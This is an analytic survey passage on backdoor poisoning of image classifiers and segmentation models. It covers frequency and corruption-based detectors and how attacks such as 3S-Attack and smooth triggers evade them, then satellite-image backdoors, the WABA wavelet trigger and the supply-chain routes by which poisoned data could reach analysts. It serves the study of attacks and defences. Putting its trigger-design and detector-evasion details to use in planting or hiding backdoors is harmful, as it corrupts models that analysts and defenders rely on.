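Some detectors work without knowing the trigger or assuming that all images share a patch. The frequency-based detector by Zeng and colleagues, which easily caught blended triggers, treats an image as a sum of cosine waves. Broad areas of colour appear as low-frequency waves, and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels appear as high-frequency waves. The high-frequency waves are weak in natural photographs.

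For a row of four pixels $x_0$ to $x_3$, the strength of the fastest wave, apart from a constant factor, is

$$F_3 = \sum_{j=0}^{3} x_j\cos\!\Big(\frac{3\pi}{4}\big(j+\tfrac12\big)\Big).$$

The smooth pixels from the blending example, 100, 104, 108 and 112, give about −1. Blending at a ratio of 0.2 changes them to 130, 83, 136 and 90, which give 64. A change that looks like faint speckling to a person is therefore very noticeable in the frequencies.

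The detector caught 98.5% of the triggered images on average, although none of the triggers in the test were in its training data. A detector trained on pixels instead of frequencies caught only 30.9% of the blended CIFAR-10 images.

The detector depends on the trigger adding high frequencies to the image. Zeng and colleagues showed this themselves by designing a smooth trigger, filtering out high frequencies at every step of the search. The trigger succeeded 97.25% of the time on CIFAR-10. The detector reached 82.5% accuracy on this trigger only after further training on images that contained it.

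WaNet moves existing content and averages neighbouring pixels, so it adds little fine detail. *3S-Attack* retested the detector, which examines image frequencies, and found that it caught 6.1% of WaNet images on German traffic signs and 4.4% on a set of animal photographs. For ISSBA, which like WaNet is supposed to be invisible to people, the rates were 100% and 99.2%.

### Damaging the image in several ways

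A detector called TeCo, short for test-time corruption robustness consistency evaluation, needs only the class that the model outputs. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that backdoored models tolerate different kinds of image corruption about equally well on clean images but very unevenly on triggered ones. One kind of corruption may destroy a trigger at once while another leaves it working.

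The defender applies 15 kinds of damage to an image, each at five increasing levels, and records the level at which each kind first changes the model's answer. If the answer never changes, the defender records 6. The score is the standard deviation of these numbers. With only four kinds of damage, a clean image might give 3, 3, 4 and 3, for a score of 0.4. A triggered image might give 1, 6, 6 and 2, for a score of 2.3.

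Liu and colleagues compared TeCo with STRIP and the frequency-based detector. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The results on convolutional networks included:

| | STRIP | Frequencies | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.395 | 0.566 | 0.915 |
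| WaNet, traffic signs | 0.356 | 0.483 | 0.954 |
| WaNet, 200 ImageNet classes | 0.584 | 0.484 | 0.987 |
| ISSBA, CIFAR-10 | 0.364 | 0.896 | 0.868 |
| ISSBA, traffic signs | 0.641 | 0.544 | 0.943 |
| ISSBA, 200 ImageNet classes | 0.765 | 0.994 | 0.922 |

TeCo therefore detects both attacks well, although neither leaves a patch to reconstruct. The frequency-based detector performed close to chance against ISSBA on traffic signs, where *3S-Attack* had reported a 100% detection rate. The ISSBA images in *3S-Attack* had a PSNR of only 19.0 decibels on that dataset, so their triggers may have been stronger.

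Even with a good AUROC, the defender still has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 1 for every attack and dataset, TeCo's accuracy averaged about 79%. TeCo can also need up to 75 extra runs of the model for each image.

An attacker who controls training can try to make the model react to image damage in the same way with and without the trigger. Liu and colleagues conclude that this weakens the attack. The success rate of *BadNets* fell from 95.0% to as little as 30.0%. But for ISSBA on CIFAR-10, one setting reduced TeCo's AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591 with only modest drops in the success rate, from 97.2% to 91.7%, and in accuracy on clean images, from 92.7% to 89.8%. The same setting did not evade TeCo on traffic signs or CIFAR-100, where the AUROC stayed above 0.91. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), which applies a similar test to models that locate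 objects, also reports that attackers can partly evade the test but lose much of their success.

### Newer detectors and their limits

In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) repeated the TeCo tests on CIFAR-10 and got similar results for WaNet (0.923) and ISSBA (0.901). But they measured 0.675 for blending, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 0.935.

Their own method changes the model instead of the image. It multiplies the parameters of the normalisation layers, which rescale the features, by 1.5 in a growing number of the network's last layers. The model's confidence then falls on clean images but mostly holds on triggered ones. The detection AUROC was 0.984 for WaNet and 1.000 for ISSBA. The defender needs 100 clean images and access to the model's weights.

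Despite its high AUROC, the detector wrongly flagged clean images far more often when they belonged to the target class. In the WaNet model, it flagged 69.2% of clean target-class images and 8.2% of other clean images. For ISSBA, the rates were 17.2% and 0.6%. Hou and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that large enough features push any image towards the target class. Clean images from that class could therefore keep their label for the same reason as triggered ones.

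A defender who suspects a warp can also search for one. The search by Popovic and colleagues separated WaNet models from clean ones perfectly on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the best warp it found scored 99.9% on average in all-to-one WaNet models and 28.8% in clean ones. The search only covered grids of 3 to 6 control points per side, like those in the original attack. WaNet needed much finer grids to work on larger photographs, and each additional control point adds two numbers to the search.

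In *Beyond Small Patches* (September 2026), Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy present TRIM, a defence that repairs an image before the model classifies it. TRIM divides the image into regions, replaces one region at a time with plausible new content, and treats a region as suspicious if replacing it changes the model's answer. It skips large regions because replacing the main object would change the answer even in a clean image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report attack success rates as low as 1.16%, and their tests include blended triggers. However, a warp or an ISSBA residual covers the whole image, so most of the trigger would remain after TRIM replaced a small region.

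*3S-Attack* was designed to evade several kinds of detector at once. The attacker trains a clean model and uses it to find the frequencies that matter most in a picture from the target class. The trigger moves the same frequencies in other pictures towards their values in that picture, with a limit on how much any pixel can change. On CIFAR-10, the attack had a success rate of 89.3% and a PSNR of 35.7 decibels. The frequency-based detector caught at most 1.5% of the attack's images in tests on traffic signs and animals, and STRIP could not separate them from clean ones.

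Activation clustering, a 2018 method that groups training images by their features, still revealed the target class on both datasets. The attacker can choose which frequencies to change but cannot control how the victim's network represents them.

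## The first backdoors in satellite image models

Analysts use models to find buildings, map land use and monitor industrial sites in satellite images, often in places where the answers are hard to check on the ground. In 2022, Ethan Brewer, Jason Lin and Dan Runfola published the first study of backdoors in such models. Other researchers had already developed invisible and sample-specific triggers for everyday photographs, but Brewer, Lin and Runfola started with a much simpler trigger, a white square of 25 by 25 pixels.

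### How images from above differ from photographs

An ordinary photograph has three colour channels, while many satellite sensors also record spectral bands outside the visible range. Satellite images also vary more in scale, have no natural top or bottom, and often come as huge scenes that developers cut into tiles. Labelled examples are scarce, so developers depend on shared datasets and pre-trained networks. Researchers have tested few of these differences separately, so most of what follows about whether they help an attacker is inference.

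A colour picture can show only three bands at a time, so a trigger in another band could escape notice. Some later attacks put triggers in single bands. But extra bands could also help a defender, because real materials reflect each band in characteristic ways (plants, for example, are bright in near-infrared), and a crude trigger might not reproduce these patterns.

Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* that an extra band does not by itself protect a model from backdoors. They trained semantic segmentation models on satellite images of three US cities, using colour, near-infrared or both. In 10% of the training images, they inserted a black line or a 50-by-50-pixel black square and relabelled all the foliage as buildings. When the trigger appeared in test images, the attack's success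 rate, measured on pixels, was between 92.1% and 93.7% for every model. Bishoff and colleagues conclude that adding a band makes models more accurate but easier to attack. The evidence that it makes them easier to attack is weak, because the success rates for each trigger differed by at most 1.6 percentage points between models. With the square, one of the two models that used all the bands had the same rate as the model that used near-infrared alone.

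Varying scale is mainly a problem for attackers who use a real object as the trigger. Someone who edits images can make the trigger the same number of pixels wide every time. But a 10-metre-wide white sheet would be 33 pixels wide at a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, 14 at 70 centimetres and only one at 10 metres. In their review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022) name changes in viewpoint and changes over time as two key challenges for physical adversarial examples. Physical triggers probably face the same difficulties, since a satellite may pass at another angle or in another season.

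Overhead images have no fixed up direction, so developers can rotate and flip them freely during training. This would move a patch out of its corner, and such movement made the one-corner trigger of Tsipras and colleagues almost useless. A plain square that works anywhere in the image should be less affected, because it looks the same after a quarter turn.

Cutting scenes into tiles can damage a trigger that the attacker added to the whole scene. If the tiles are $T$ pixels wide and do not overlap, the chance that a tile edge cuts through a randomly placed square trigger of width $w$ is

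$$1-\left(\frac{T-w+1}{T}\right)^2.$$

For a 50-pixel square, this is about 9% with the 1,024-pixel tiles that Bishoff and colleagues used and 35% with 256-pixel tiles. But tiling multiplies the attacker's influence, because one altered scene can become hundreds of training images.

When labeled images are scarce, a few poisoned ones make up a larger share of the training set, but a person can also inspect the whole set more easily. Hyperspectral images have many narrow bands, and Xu and colleagues report that this, together with limited training data, makes adversarial examples a more serious threat. Whether the same is true of backdoors is an open question.

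### A white square on land-use and road images

Brewer's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning from Space* (2022), includes the backdoor study and describes attacks on models trained on two datasets. One was UC Merced, a public collection of land-use images that researchers often use to test scene classification. The other was a set of road images that Brewer had also used to estimate road quality from above.

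For the road-quality work, thirty people drove around Virginia with a phone app that recorded how much their vehicles shook. They also judged the road surface by eye and feel, and Brewer used these judgements to decide how much shaking meant a high-, middle- or low-quality road. The resulting dataset had 53,686 labelled images, of which 47,557 showed high-quality roads, 5,417 middle-quality and 712 low-quality. If an attacker added 71 poisoned images labelled "low quality", those images would make up 0.13% of the dataset but 9% of the low-quality class.

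Wrong labels are probably much harder to notice here than on traffic signs, because few people could confidently tell from an overhead image that a road labelled "middle" should be "high". A filter that flags images with a high loss would also be unreliable, because the best road-quality model was only 80.0% accurate, so many honestly labelled images would have a high loss too. An attacker might therefore not need a clean-label attack to get past an inspection.

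The white square's success rate ranged from 0 to 100%. According to Brewer, it depended strongly on which classes the attacker combined and on features common in satellite images. In the digit experiments in *BadNets*, by contrast, the trigger worked for every pair of classes. Because the square's success varies so much between class combinations, an average would be a poor guide to the risk to a particular satellite model.

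Part of the reason may be that a white square isn't unusual in an image of a town. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the resolution of both datasets, 25 pixels cover 7.5 metres, about the width of a small roof. Suppose a training set contains 100 poisoned images with the square and the label "forest", and 300 clean images of towns with a similar white roof. A model that labelled every image with a white square "forest" would get 100 images right and 300 wrong. To lower its loss, it has to learn what distinguishes the trigger from a roof, such as its perfectly straight edges. In *BadNets*, the trigger was in a corner that was otherwise always black, so the model did not have to learn such a distinction.

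Brewer, Lin and Runfola then tried to detect the attack and repair the models with two existing defences, activation clustering and Neural Cleanse. Both were generally ineffective. This is surprising because Neural Cleanse was designed to find triggers like this one, a small, visible patch that is the same in every image.

The data may explain some of it, because a land-use class can contain scenes that look very different, so activation clustering might find two clear groups even in a clean class. Some of the attacks also barely worked, and a defence cannot find a backdoor that the model has not learned. Both explanations are inferences.

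The study ends by proposing Class Similarity-Enhanced Activation Clustering, a method that accounts for how similar the classes are to each other. Brewer presents it as a way to diagnose whether a model is vulnerable to poisoning, so it complements defences that remove a backdoor.

### A patch that failed to hide buildings

A year later, a different group tried a more realistic attack and had little success. In *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues, 2023), the attacker wants to hide buildings from a model that decides whether an image contains any. The attacker can place a patterned object on the ground where a satellite will photograph it, but cannot edit the training files or choose the labels.

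Lanier and colleagues simulated this with satellite images of Shanghai from SpaceNet, a public dataset:

1. They computed a patch that already misled a similar model, using either projected gradient descent (PGD) or a generative adversarial network (GAN).
2. They blended the patch into training images without buildings, avoiding open water, where nobody could easily place a real patch. These images kept their correct label, "no building".
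3. They trained a classifier on the clean and poisoned images, starting from ResNet-152, a large pre-trained network.
4. They put the patch on the roofs of buildings in the test images, using another model to find the outlines of the buildings.

If the attack worked, the classifier would report that there was no building. Lanier and colleagues measured its accuracy on patched images, where a lower figure is better for the attacker, instead of an attack success rate. They give all results as a percentage of the 93% accuracy of a model without a backdoor:

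| Poisoning rate | PGD patch, clean images | PGD patch, patched images | GAN patch, clean images | GAN patch, patched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 101% | 98% | 89% |
| 10% | 98% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 15% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| 30% | 95% | 97% | 97% | 96% |

In the attacker's best case, accuracy on patched images fell from 93% to about 83%. In the other seven cases, the model did about as well on patched images as on clean ones, or slightly better. The one apparent success is doubtful because poisoning ten times as many images with the same kind of patch removed the effect, when it would normally make a working backdoor stronger. Lanier and colleagues, who themselves call the attack very weak, report no repeated runs, so the drop may just reflect variation between training runs.

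They suggest that the model may not have been accurate enough for the attack to work, but this seems unlikely to be the main problem, since WaNet worked on a much less accurate face model. They also suggest that the patch may have varied too much between images. ISSBA works even though its trigger varies from image to image, but it also gives the poisoned images wrong labels, which helps the attack.

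The most convincing explanation is that the model could predict the label from the scene alone, because every patched training image showed a place without buildings. Tsipras and colleagues solved the same problem by altering the whole photograph, but an attacker who can only put objects on the ground cannot do that.

The failure is therefore better explained by the correctly labelled patches than by the satellite images. In the same year, the black shapes used by Bishoff and colleagues succeeded more than 92% of the time, but that attack changed the labels and targeted a different task.

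### How poisoned images could reach an analyst

A satellite image passes through many hands before an analyst sees a model's answer. An attacker could interfere at several points:

- *On the ground.* Someone could place objects where a satellite will photograph them, as in the Shanghai simulation. This requires no access to any computer, but gives the attacker no control over the labels.
- *Collection and processing.* A supplier could alter the images before selling them. Bishoff and colleagues point to the growing number of companies that both collect satellite images and make data products from them. They could not find published details of how the colour images in their own dataset had been processed, so a buyer might struggle to tell tampering from ordinary sharpening.
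- *Labelling.* Contributors could supply wrong labels. Brewer's road labels depended on the judgement of thirty drivers.
- *Shared datasets.* An attacker could publish a poisoned dataset, or a poisoned copy of a well-known one. Bishoff and colleagues consider data poisoning one of the more practical attacks because researchers in this field often download data from unregulated sources.
- *Training.* Someone who trains the model for the analyst, or publishes a pre-trained network, has the most control.

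Pre-trained networks are especially useful where labels are scarce. Brewer adapted a road-quality model trained on Virginia to Nigeria with 1,000 images, and it reached an accuracy of 94.0%. A backdoor in the original model might have survived this adaptation, as the one in *BadNets* partly survived retraining on Swedish traffic signs, but Brewer did not test this.

After planting a backdoor, the attacker still has to get the trigger into an image that the model analyses later. RAND, a US research organisation, notes that changing every pixel slightly is impractical in the physical world, because an attacker is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into a remote sensor. RAND was discussing adversarial examples, but the same problem applies to blended, warped and steganographic triggers. To use them, the attacker would need access to the image after the satellite had recorded it. It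 is easier to imagine putting a white square in the scene itself, as a painted roof or a sheet on the ground.

Ordinary processing could also destroy a faint trigger. Bishoff and colleagues converted their images from 16 bits per value to 8 and then adjusted the contrast of each band. If the conversion divides by 256 and rounds, 20,000 and 20,001 both become 78, and a message hidden in the last bit disappears. An attacker can avoid this by adding the trigger after processing.

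The main worry is military and political use. geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)*, the William & Mary programme on which Brewer worked, began in summer 2019 and describes satellite image models as a critical part of national security infrastructure. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), a poster for a conference on the nuclear test-ban treaty, lists data poisoning as one of four threats to AI analysis of satellite images for arms control. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published at the US military academy at West Point, discusses poisoning both as a weapon the United States could use against other countries' military systems and as a danger to its own. In May 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article on threats to AI-powered satellite analysis that cites the study by Brewer, Lin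 and Runfola and the later wavelet attack.

No one has publicly documented a backdoor attack on a satellite image model in real use. All the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted backdoors in their own models. A real attack could remain unknown, because a good backdoor is hard to notice and an intelligence agency that found one would have reasons to keep it secret.

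## Blending a trigger into the coarse content of satellite images

Anyone looking at an image can see the white square that Brewer, Lin and Runfola used. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, wanted a trigger for satellite and aerial images that people would overlook. Their wavelet transform-based attack, WABA, mixes a second picture into the original, as a blended trigger does, but uses only its coarse content, meaning its broad areas of light and colour. It leaves the original's edges and fine texture unchanged.

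The attacker changes training images and their labels but doesn't need to control the training process. To use the backdoor, the attacker must edit a new image in the same way, so they can't paint this trigger on a roof.

### Separating coarse content from detail

A wavelet transform passes two kinds of filter over an image. One averages neighbouring pixels to produce approximation coefficients, and the other takes their differences to produce detail coefficients. The reverse transform can rebuild the image exactly from these coefficients.

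The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, works on blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. It replaces the four values with their average and three differences: left against right, top against bottom, and one diagonal against the other. Take a block from a satellite image and the matching block from the trigger picture, with pixels listed from top left to bottom right:

| | Pixels | Average | Left–right | Top–bottom | Diagonal |
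|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 100, 110, 120, 130 | 115 | −5 | −10 | 0 |
| Trigger | 200, 40, 60, 180 | 120 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| WABA at $\alpha = 0.4$ | 102, 112, 122, 132 | 117 | −5 | −10 | 0 |
| Pixel blending at $\alpha = 0.4$ | 140, 82, 96, 150 | 117 | 1 | −6 | 28 |

WABA blends only the averages, which gives $0.6 \times 115 + 0.4 \times 120 = 117$, and keeps the original image's three differences, so every pixel rises by 2. Pixel blending gives the same average but also adds the trigger's strong diagonal contrast, which makes the smooth block speckled.

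In general, with $x$ for the image, $t$ for the trigger picture and Rec for the reverse transform, the poisoned image is

$$\hat{x} = \text{Rec}\big((1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{app}} + \alpha\,t_{\text{app}},\; x_{\text{det}}\big).$$

The transform is linear, so this is the same as

$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha\big(C(t) - C(x)\big),$$

where $C$ keeps the coarse content of a picture and discards the rest. Pixel blending is $x + \alpha(t - x)$. It adds the trigger's detail, and it also fades the image's own detail to 60% of its strength when $\alpha$ is 0.4. WABA does neither.

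Each time the attacker reapplies the transform to the averages, the approximation gets coarser. After two levels, each Haar average covers 4 by 4 pixels, so a 256-by-256 image has 64 by 64 averages per colour. Dräger and colleagues used two levels in their main experiments. They used the bior4.4 wavelet instead of Haar because it gave the most consistent results across their datasets. Its filters are longer and overlap from block to block.

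### Trigger pictures made from the dataset

A cartoon would look out of place in an aerial photograph even with its fine detail removed. Dräger and colleagues instead built their trigger pictures from ten images of different classes in the dataset. They used two methods from earlier work on adversarial examples for remote sensing.

The Mixup trigger is the average of the ten images:

$$t = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i$$

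Averaging the images removes most edges and leaves a dull, blurry picture. The Mixcut trigger instead joins one strip from each image, so each strip keeps its full contrast.

Mixcut usually made the attack on scene classification more successful, but it left visible bands in the poisoned images, like a watermark. The bands are mostly coarse content, which WABA keeps, because they are far wider than the 4-pixel blocks of a two-level transform (about 26 pixels each, if ten strips share 256 pixels equally). Dräger and colleagues attribute the bands to the fine detail that Mixcut preserves, but that can't be the whole explanation, because WABA removes the trigger's fine detail before blending.

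The formula also suggests that, if $t$ is nearly uniform, the Mixup trigger pulls broad light and dark areas towards the same shade, reducing their contrast by about 40% while edges stay sharp. Light haze or a contrast adjustment might have a similar effect on a clean satellite image, or might undo the trigger. Dräger and colleagues did not test either possibility.

### Shifting every label by one

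WABA has no single target label. A poisoned image of class $y$ gets the label

$$\hat{y} = (y + 1) \bmod K,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. If the class numbers follow the alphabetical list for UC Merced, a triggered forest becomes a "freeway" and a triggered tennis court, last in the list, becomes "agricultural". This is an all-to-all attack.

The poisoning rate was 30%. UC Merced has 2,100 images in 21 classes, and half of them formed the training set, so the attacker poisoned 315 of 1,050 images, or about 15 of the 50 in each class. Anyone who checked the labels would notice the attack, however well the trigger was hidden, because almost a third of the pictures in the "freeway" folder would show forests.

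The second classification dataset, AID, has 10,000 Google Earth images in 30 classes, again split in half. Its images are 600 pixels wide and have resolutions from 0.5 to 8 metres per pixel, whereas all UC Merced images are at 0.3 metres. The researchers resized every image to 256 by 256 pixels before giving it to the model.

### Results on scene classification

Dräger and colleagues compared WABA with the *BadNets* method, using a white diagonal pattern in the middle of the image, with Brewer's white square in the top left corner, and with WaNet's warp. They counted an attack as successful whenever the model misclassified a triggered image, even if its answer was not the label the attacker had trained it to give. The results for ResNet18 were:

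| | UC Merced: clean images correct | UC Merced: triggered images wrong | AID: clean images correct | AID: triggered images wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.71% | – | 94.66% | – |
| *BadNets* | 86.67% | 42.38% | 93.36% | 92.52% |
| White square | 83.71% | 45.05% | 93.14% | 93.56% |
| WaNet | 82.67% | 21.33% | 76.84% | 23.86% |
| WABA, Mixup | 92.19% | 73.33% | 91.72% | 96.22% |
| WABA, Mixcut | 93.81% | 88.76% | 93.56% | 97.56% |

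On UC Merced, WABA with Mixcut did best on all four networks. On AID, the white square had a slightly higher success rate on three of the four, reaching 99.62% on DenseNet121. A plain square is therefore at least as strong a trigger as WABA when there is enough training data. With only 50 images per class and 15 passes through them, most of the networks had trouble learning any small trigger, but AlexNet still misclassified 86.29% of images with the square.

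The Mixup version also worked on a wider set of 16 networks. On AID, its success rate was between 93.12% and 98.50%. On UC Merced, its success rate ranged from 66.57% to 92.86%, and accuracy on clean images was 2 to 14 points lower than for a model without the backdoor. The largest drop, for VGG11, was from 95.05% to 81.33%, which would make many users suspicious.

### What counting every error hides

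Because any misclassification counts as a successful attack, an inaccurate model gets a high success rate even without a backdoor. The WaNet model on UC Merced misclassified 17.33% of clean images, so its attack success rate of 21.33% is only 4 points above its clean error rate. For WABA with Mixup, the gap is 65.5 points.

A trigger can also cause errors in a model with no backdoor, as the yellow square did on the traffic signs in *BadNets*. Dräger and colleagues don't report a control test in which a model trained on clean data classifies WABA's triggered images, so some of the errors on UC Merced could come from the altered colours rather than the backdoor.

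The AID results are harder to explain that way. Random guessing among 30 classes would be right 3.3% of the time, and eight of the 16 networks were right less often than that on triggered images. This suggests that they had learned from the shifted labels to avoid the correct class. But the figures don't include how often a model gave the next class in the list, so they are weak evidence of how well an attacker could choose the wrong answer.

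Later tests on ordinary photographs show that WABA can make a model give an answer the attacker chose. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WPDA*, gave WABA a single target label on CIFAR-10 and counted only that label as a success. WABA succeeded 86.16% of the time with 0.1% of the training images poisoned, and 99.19% with 1%. It therefore probably doesn't need a poisoning rate anywhere near 30%, at least where the training set is large.

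### Why WaNet did so badly

WaNet failed here even though it almost always succeeded in its original all-to-one tests. The AID figures strongly suggest why. The warp raised the error rate by only 0.7 to 2.1 points on all four networks, so the models barely distinguished warped images from clean ones.

If a model cannot detect the trigger, the poisoned images are just mislabeled images, as in Nguyen and Tran's tests of very weak warps. With 30% of the labels wrong, training becomes much noisier, which would explain why the WaNet models also did so poorly on clean images. WABA had the same problem when Dräger and colleagues made the trigger too faint. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 40% reduced accuracy on clean UC Merced images from around 92% to around 63%.

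It is less clear why the models couldn't detect the warp, because the paper doesn't give WaNet's grid size or strength, or say whether the attack included the noise mode, in which the model also trains on other warps with correct labels. IARAI, the Vienna research institute where Dräger worked, published instructions with the code, but they cover only WABA.

The warp may have been too weak for the image size. The original WaNet settings move pixels by about half a pixel on average, and an earlier study found that WaNet's coarse grid failed on photographs 224 pixels wide. If the researchers warped the AID images at their full 600 pixels, shrinking them to 256 would have weakened the warp further, reducing a half-pixel shift to about a fifth of a pixel.

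But image size cannot be the only reason. In *WaveAttack*, Xia, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran WaNet with its default settings on 224-pixel photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and measured a success rate of 89.20%. Their WaNet test used one target label instead of one for each class, and 1,300 training images per class, compared with about 167 for AID and 50 for UC Merced. They also assume that a WaNet attacker controls training. WaNet may need the longer training and larger datasets that such an attacker can provide.

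The low scores are therefore weak evidence that warping is unsuitable for satellite images, especially since WaNet worked in *CLIP-Inspector*, whose test data included some satellite images.

### Blending the pixels works about as well

To find out what the wavelet step contributes, Dräger and colleagues also blended the same two trigger pictures directly into the pixels. The results for ResNet18 on UC Merced, again counting any error on a triggered image, were:

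| | Mixup: clean images correct | Mixup: triggered images wrong | Mixcut: clean images correct | Mixcut: triggered images wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 82.38% | 21.33% | 86.48% | 34.48% |
| Pixels, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 85.05% | 36.67% | 93.14% | 70.76% |
| Pixels, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 85.62% | 62.57% | 92.10% | 88.38% |
| Pixels, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 92.57% | 71.33% | 94.38% | 91.24% |
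| WABA, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 92.19% | 73.33% | 93.81% | 88.76% |

At the same blend ratio, WABA caused the model to misclassify 2 percentage points more of the test images with Mixup and 2.5 points fewer with Mixcut. These differences are 21 and 26 of the 1,050 images, and could easily change in another training run. The wavelet step does not make the backdoor noticeably stronger, so its benefit must be in how the image looks.

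Dräger and colleagues found that the pixel-blended images were easier to spot and that the Mixup version was much blurrier than the original. The formula predicts this blur, because pixel blending fades the image's own detail and the Mixup trigger has little detail to replace it.

They judged all this from example images. They report no PSNR or other measure of similarity and, unlike Nguyen and Tran with WaNet, did not ask other people to look for the trigger. They acknowledge that even the Mixup version of WABA slightly changes an image's visual style. Comparing the two methods at the same blend ratio also slightly favours WABA, because with Mixcut, pixel blending at 0.3 was as successful as WABA at 0.4. An attacker could therefore use a fainter pixel blend, and nobody has compared how the two methods look at those ratios.

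Song and colleagues are more critical. They argue that it is usually difficult to keep an image looking natural when the trigger is in its lowest frequencies, and say WABA's poisoned images are easier to spot than their own. They also judged this by eye, have a rival method, and looked at photographs of 32 and 64 pixels rather than aerial images.

### How coarse the trigger can be

Each further level of the wavelet transform leaves a coarser version of the trigger to blend in. Dräger and colleagues varied the number of levels with the Mixup trigger. The share of triggered images, or of triggered pixels for the two segmentation datasets on the right, that the model got wrong was:

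| Levels | UC Merced | AID | Vaihingen | Zurich Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.67% | 96.12% | 85.76% | 85.97% |
| 2 | 73.33% | 96.22% | 86.39% | 86.98% |
| 3 | 62.48% | 97.16% | 86.27% | 89.23% |
| 5 | 34.38% | 96.50% | 82.49% | 86.85% |
| 8 | 25.81% | 44.00% | 67.37% | 81.99% |
| 10 | 19.43% | 35.12% | 61.61% | 71.18% |

Using fewer wavelet levels makes the trigger more visible, but using many makes it too vague to learn. With the Haar wavelet, eight levels reduce a 256 × 256 pixel image to a single average per colour, so the attack could only tint the whole image. If the trigger's average red value is 120 and the image's is 90, every red value rises by 12. Clean satellite images differ this much in overall colour, so a model would struggle to recognise the tint as a trigger. The bior4.4 wavelet behaves less simply, but the results follow the same pattern.

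Part of the attack's remaining success at high levels comes from damage to the model. At ten levels, the UC Merced model misclassified 14.76% of clean images, which accounts for most of the 19.43% attack success rate.

The attacker can also keep the coarse content and blend the detail. With Mixcut, this worked about as well on UC Merced as blending the coarse content, and the model misclassified 89.13% of triggered images. With Mixup, it misclassified 64.10%, and its accuracy on clean images dropped to 74.48%, probably because the averaged picture has too little detail to serve as a trigger. Dräger and colleagues found that blending the detail preserved an image's overall style better but blurred the objects in it.

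### Getting every pixel wrong

For semantic segmentation, the attacker shifts the label of every pixel by one. Dräger and colleagues tested this on two small datasets. Vaihingen has 16 labelled aerial images of a German town at 9 centimetres per pixel, 11 of them for training. Zurich Summer has 20 satellite images at 62 centimetres per pixel, 15 of them for training. Both experiments used the near-infrared, red and green bands, but the trigger was not specific to any band.

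The success rate is now the share of pixels that the model gets wrong in triggered images. For clean images, the researchers give the mean F1 score, which balances missed pixels against false detections and averages the result over the classes. For PSPNet, a common segmentation network, the results were:

| | Vaihingen: F1 on clean images | Vaihingen: triggered pixels wrong | Zurich: F1 on clean images | Zurich: triggered pixels wrong |
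|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.06% | – | 77.94% | – |
| *BadNets* | 82.86% | 15.90% | 68.35% | 9.20% |
| White square | 82.22% | 15.50% | 78.13% | 8.56% |
| WaNet | 55.08% | 37.64% | 43.56% | 53.34% |
| WABA, Mixup | 82.32% | 85.34% | 76.82% | 90.01% |
| WABA, Mixcut | 77.89% | 86.23% | 54.18% | 86.41% |

WABA's advantage is much larger here than in scene classification. The two patches seem to have had almost no effect. On Zurich Summer, the model with the white-square backdoor did as well on clean images as the model without a backdoor, and even a model without a backdoor would get some pixels wrong. The WaNet models made more errors on triggered images, but they also did poorly on clean ones, and the success rate does not distinguish errors caused by the trigger from ordinary errors.

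Mixup was the better trigger for segmentation because it usually reduced performance on clean images less than Mixcut did, with a similar success rate. With Mixup, 14 networks all scored between 10.8% and 12.4% on triggered Vaihingen images, while most scored above 75% on clean ones.

The comparison may have put the patch triggers at a disadvantage. The researchers trained on random 256-pixel crops of much larger scenes. If they added a patch once to a whole scene and then cropped it, most crops would have had shifted labels but no trigger. A Vaihingen scene is about 2,500 by 1,900 pixels, so only about 1.5% of random crops would contain a given 25-pixel square near the middle, and almost none would contain one in the corner. WABA's trigger covers the whole scene, so every crop contains part of it.

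A second reason is that one small patch had to change the class of every pixel, including distant ones. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that distance matters. They studied backdoors in models that segment street scenes for self-driving cars. To make a model label a car as road, they blended a faint shape into the image. The attack worked 94.3% of the time with the shape at the centre of the car and 70.1% with it somewhere outside the car. When the aim was to have pavements labelled as road, the attack worked 48.6% of the time with one shape per image and 93.2% with five. Patches can therefore work well in segmentation if the attacker places them near the pixels to be changed or uses enough of them.

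Zhang and colleagues also make their attacks more precise than WABA by relabeling only one class. They describe four basic kinds of attack: turning one object into another, an object into background, background into an object, and one kind of background into another. One refinement restricts the backdoor to the single object that carries the trigger, and another restricts it to a condition such as the car being red. With PSPNet, the four basic attacks succeeded between 90.9% and 97.8% of the time. In the attack that made cars disappear, the model's benign accuracy was 57.0% on triggered images and 57.8% on clean ones.

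An analyst would have far more reason to distrust WABA's output, in which almost everything is wrong, than a map missing a single building, which might look normal. In one example from Dräger and colleagues, paved surfaces become cars, and in another, water becomes railway. The success rate also doesn't show whether the attacker got the intended map. If the Vaihingen classes are numbered in the order the paper lists them, paved surfaces should have become buildings, not cars.

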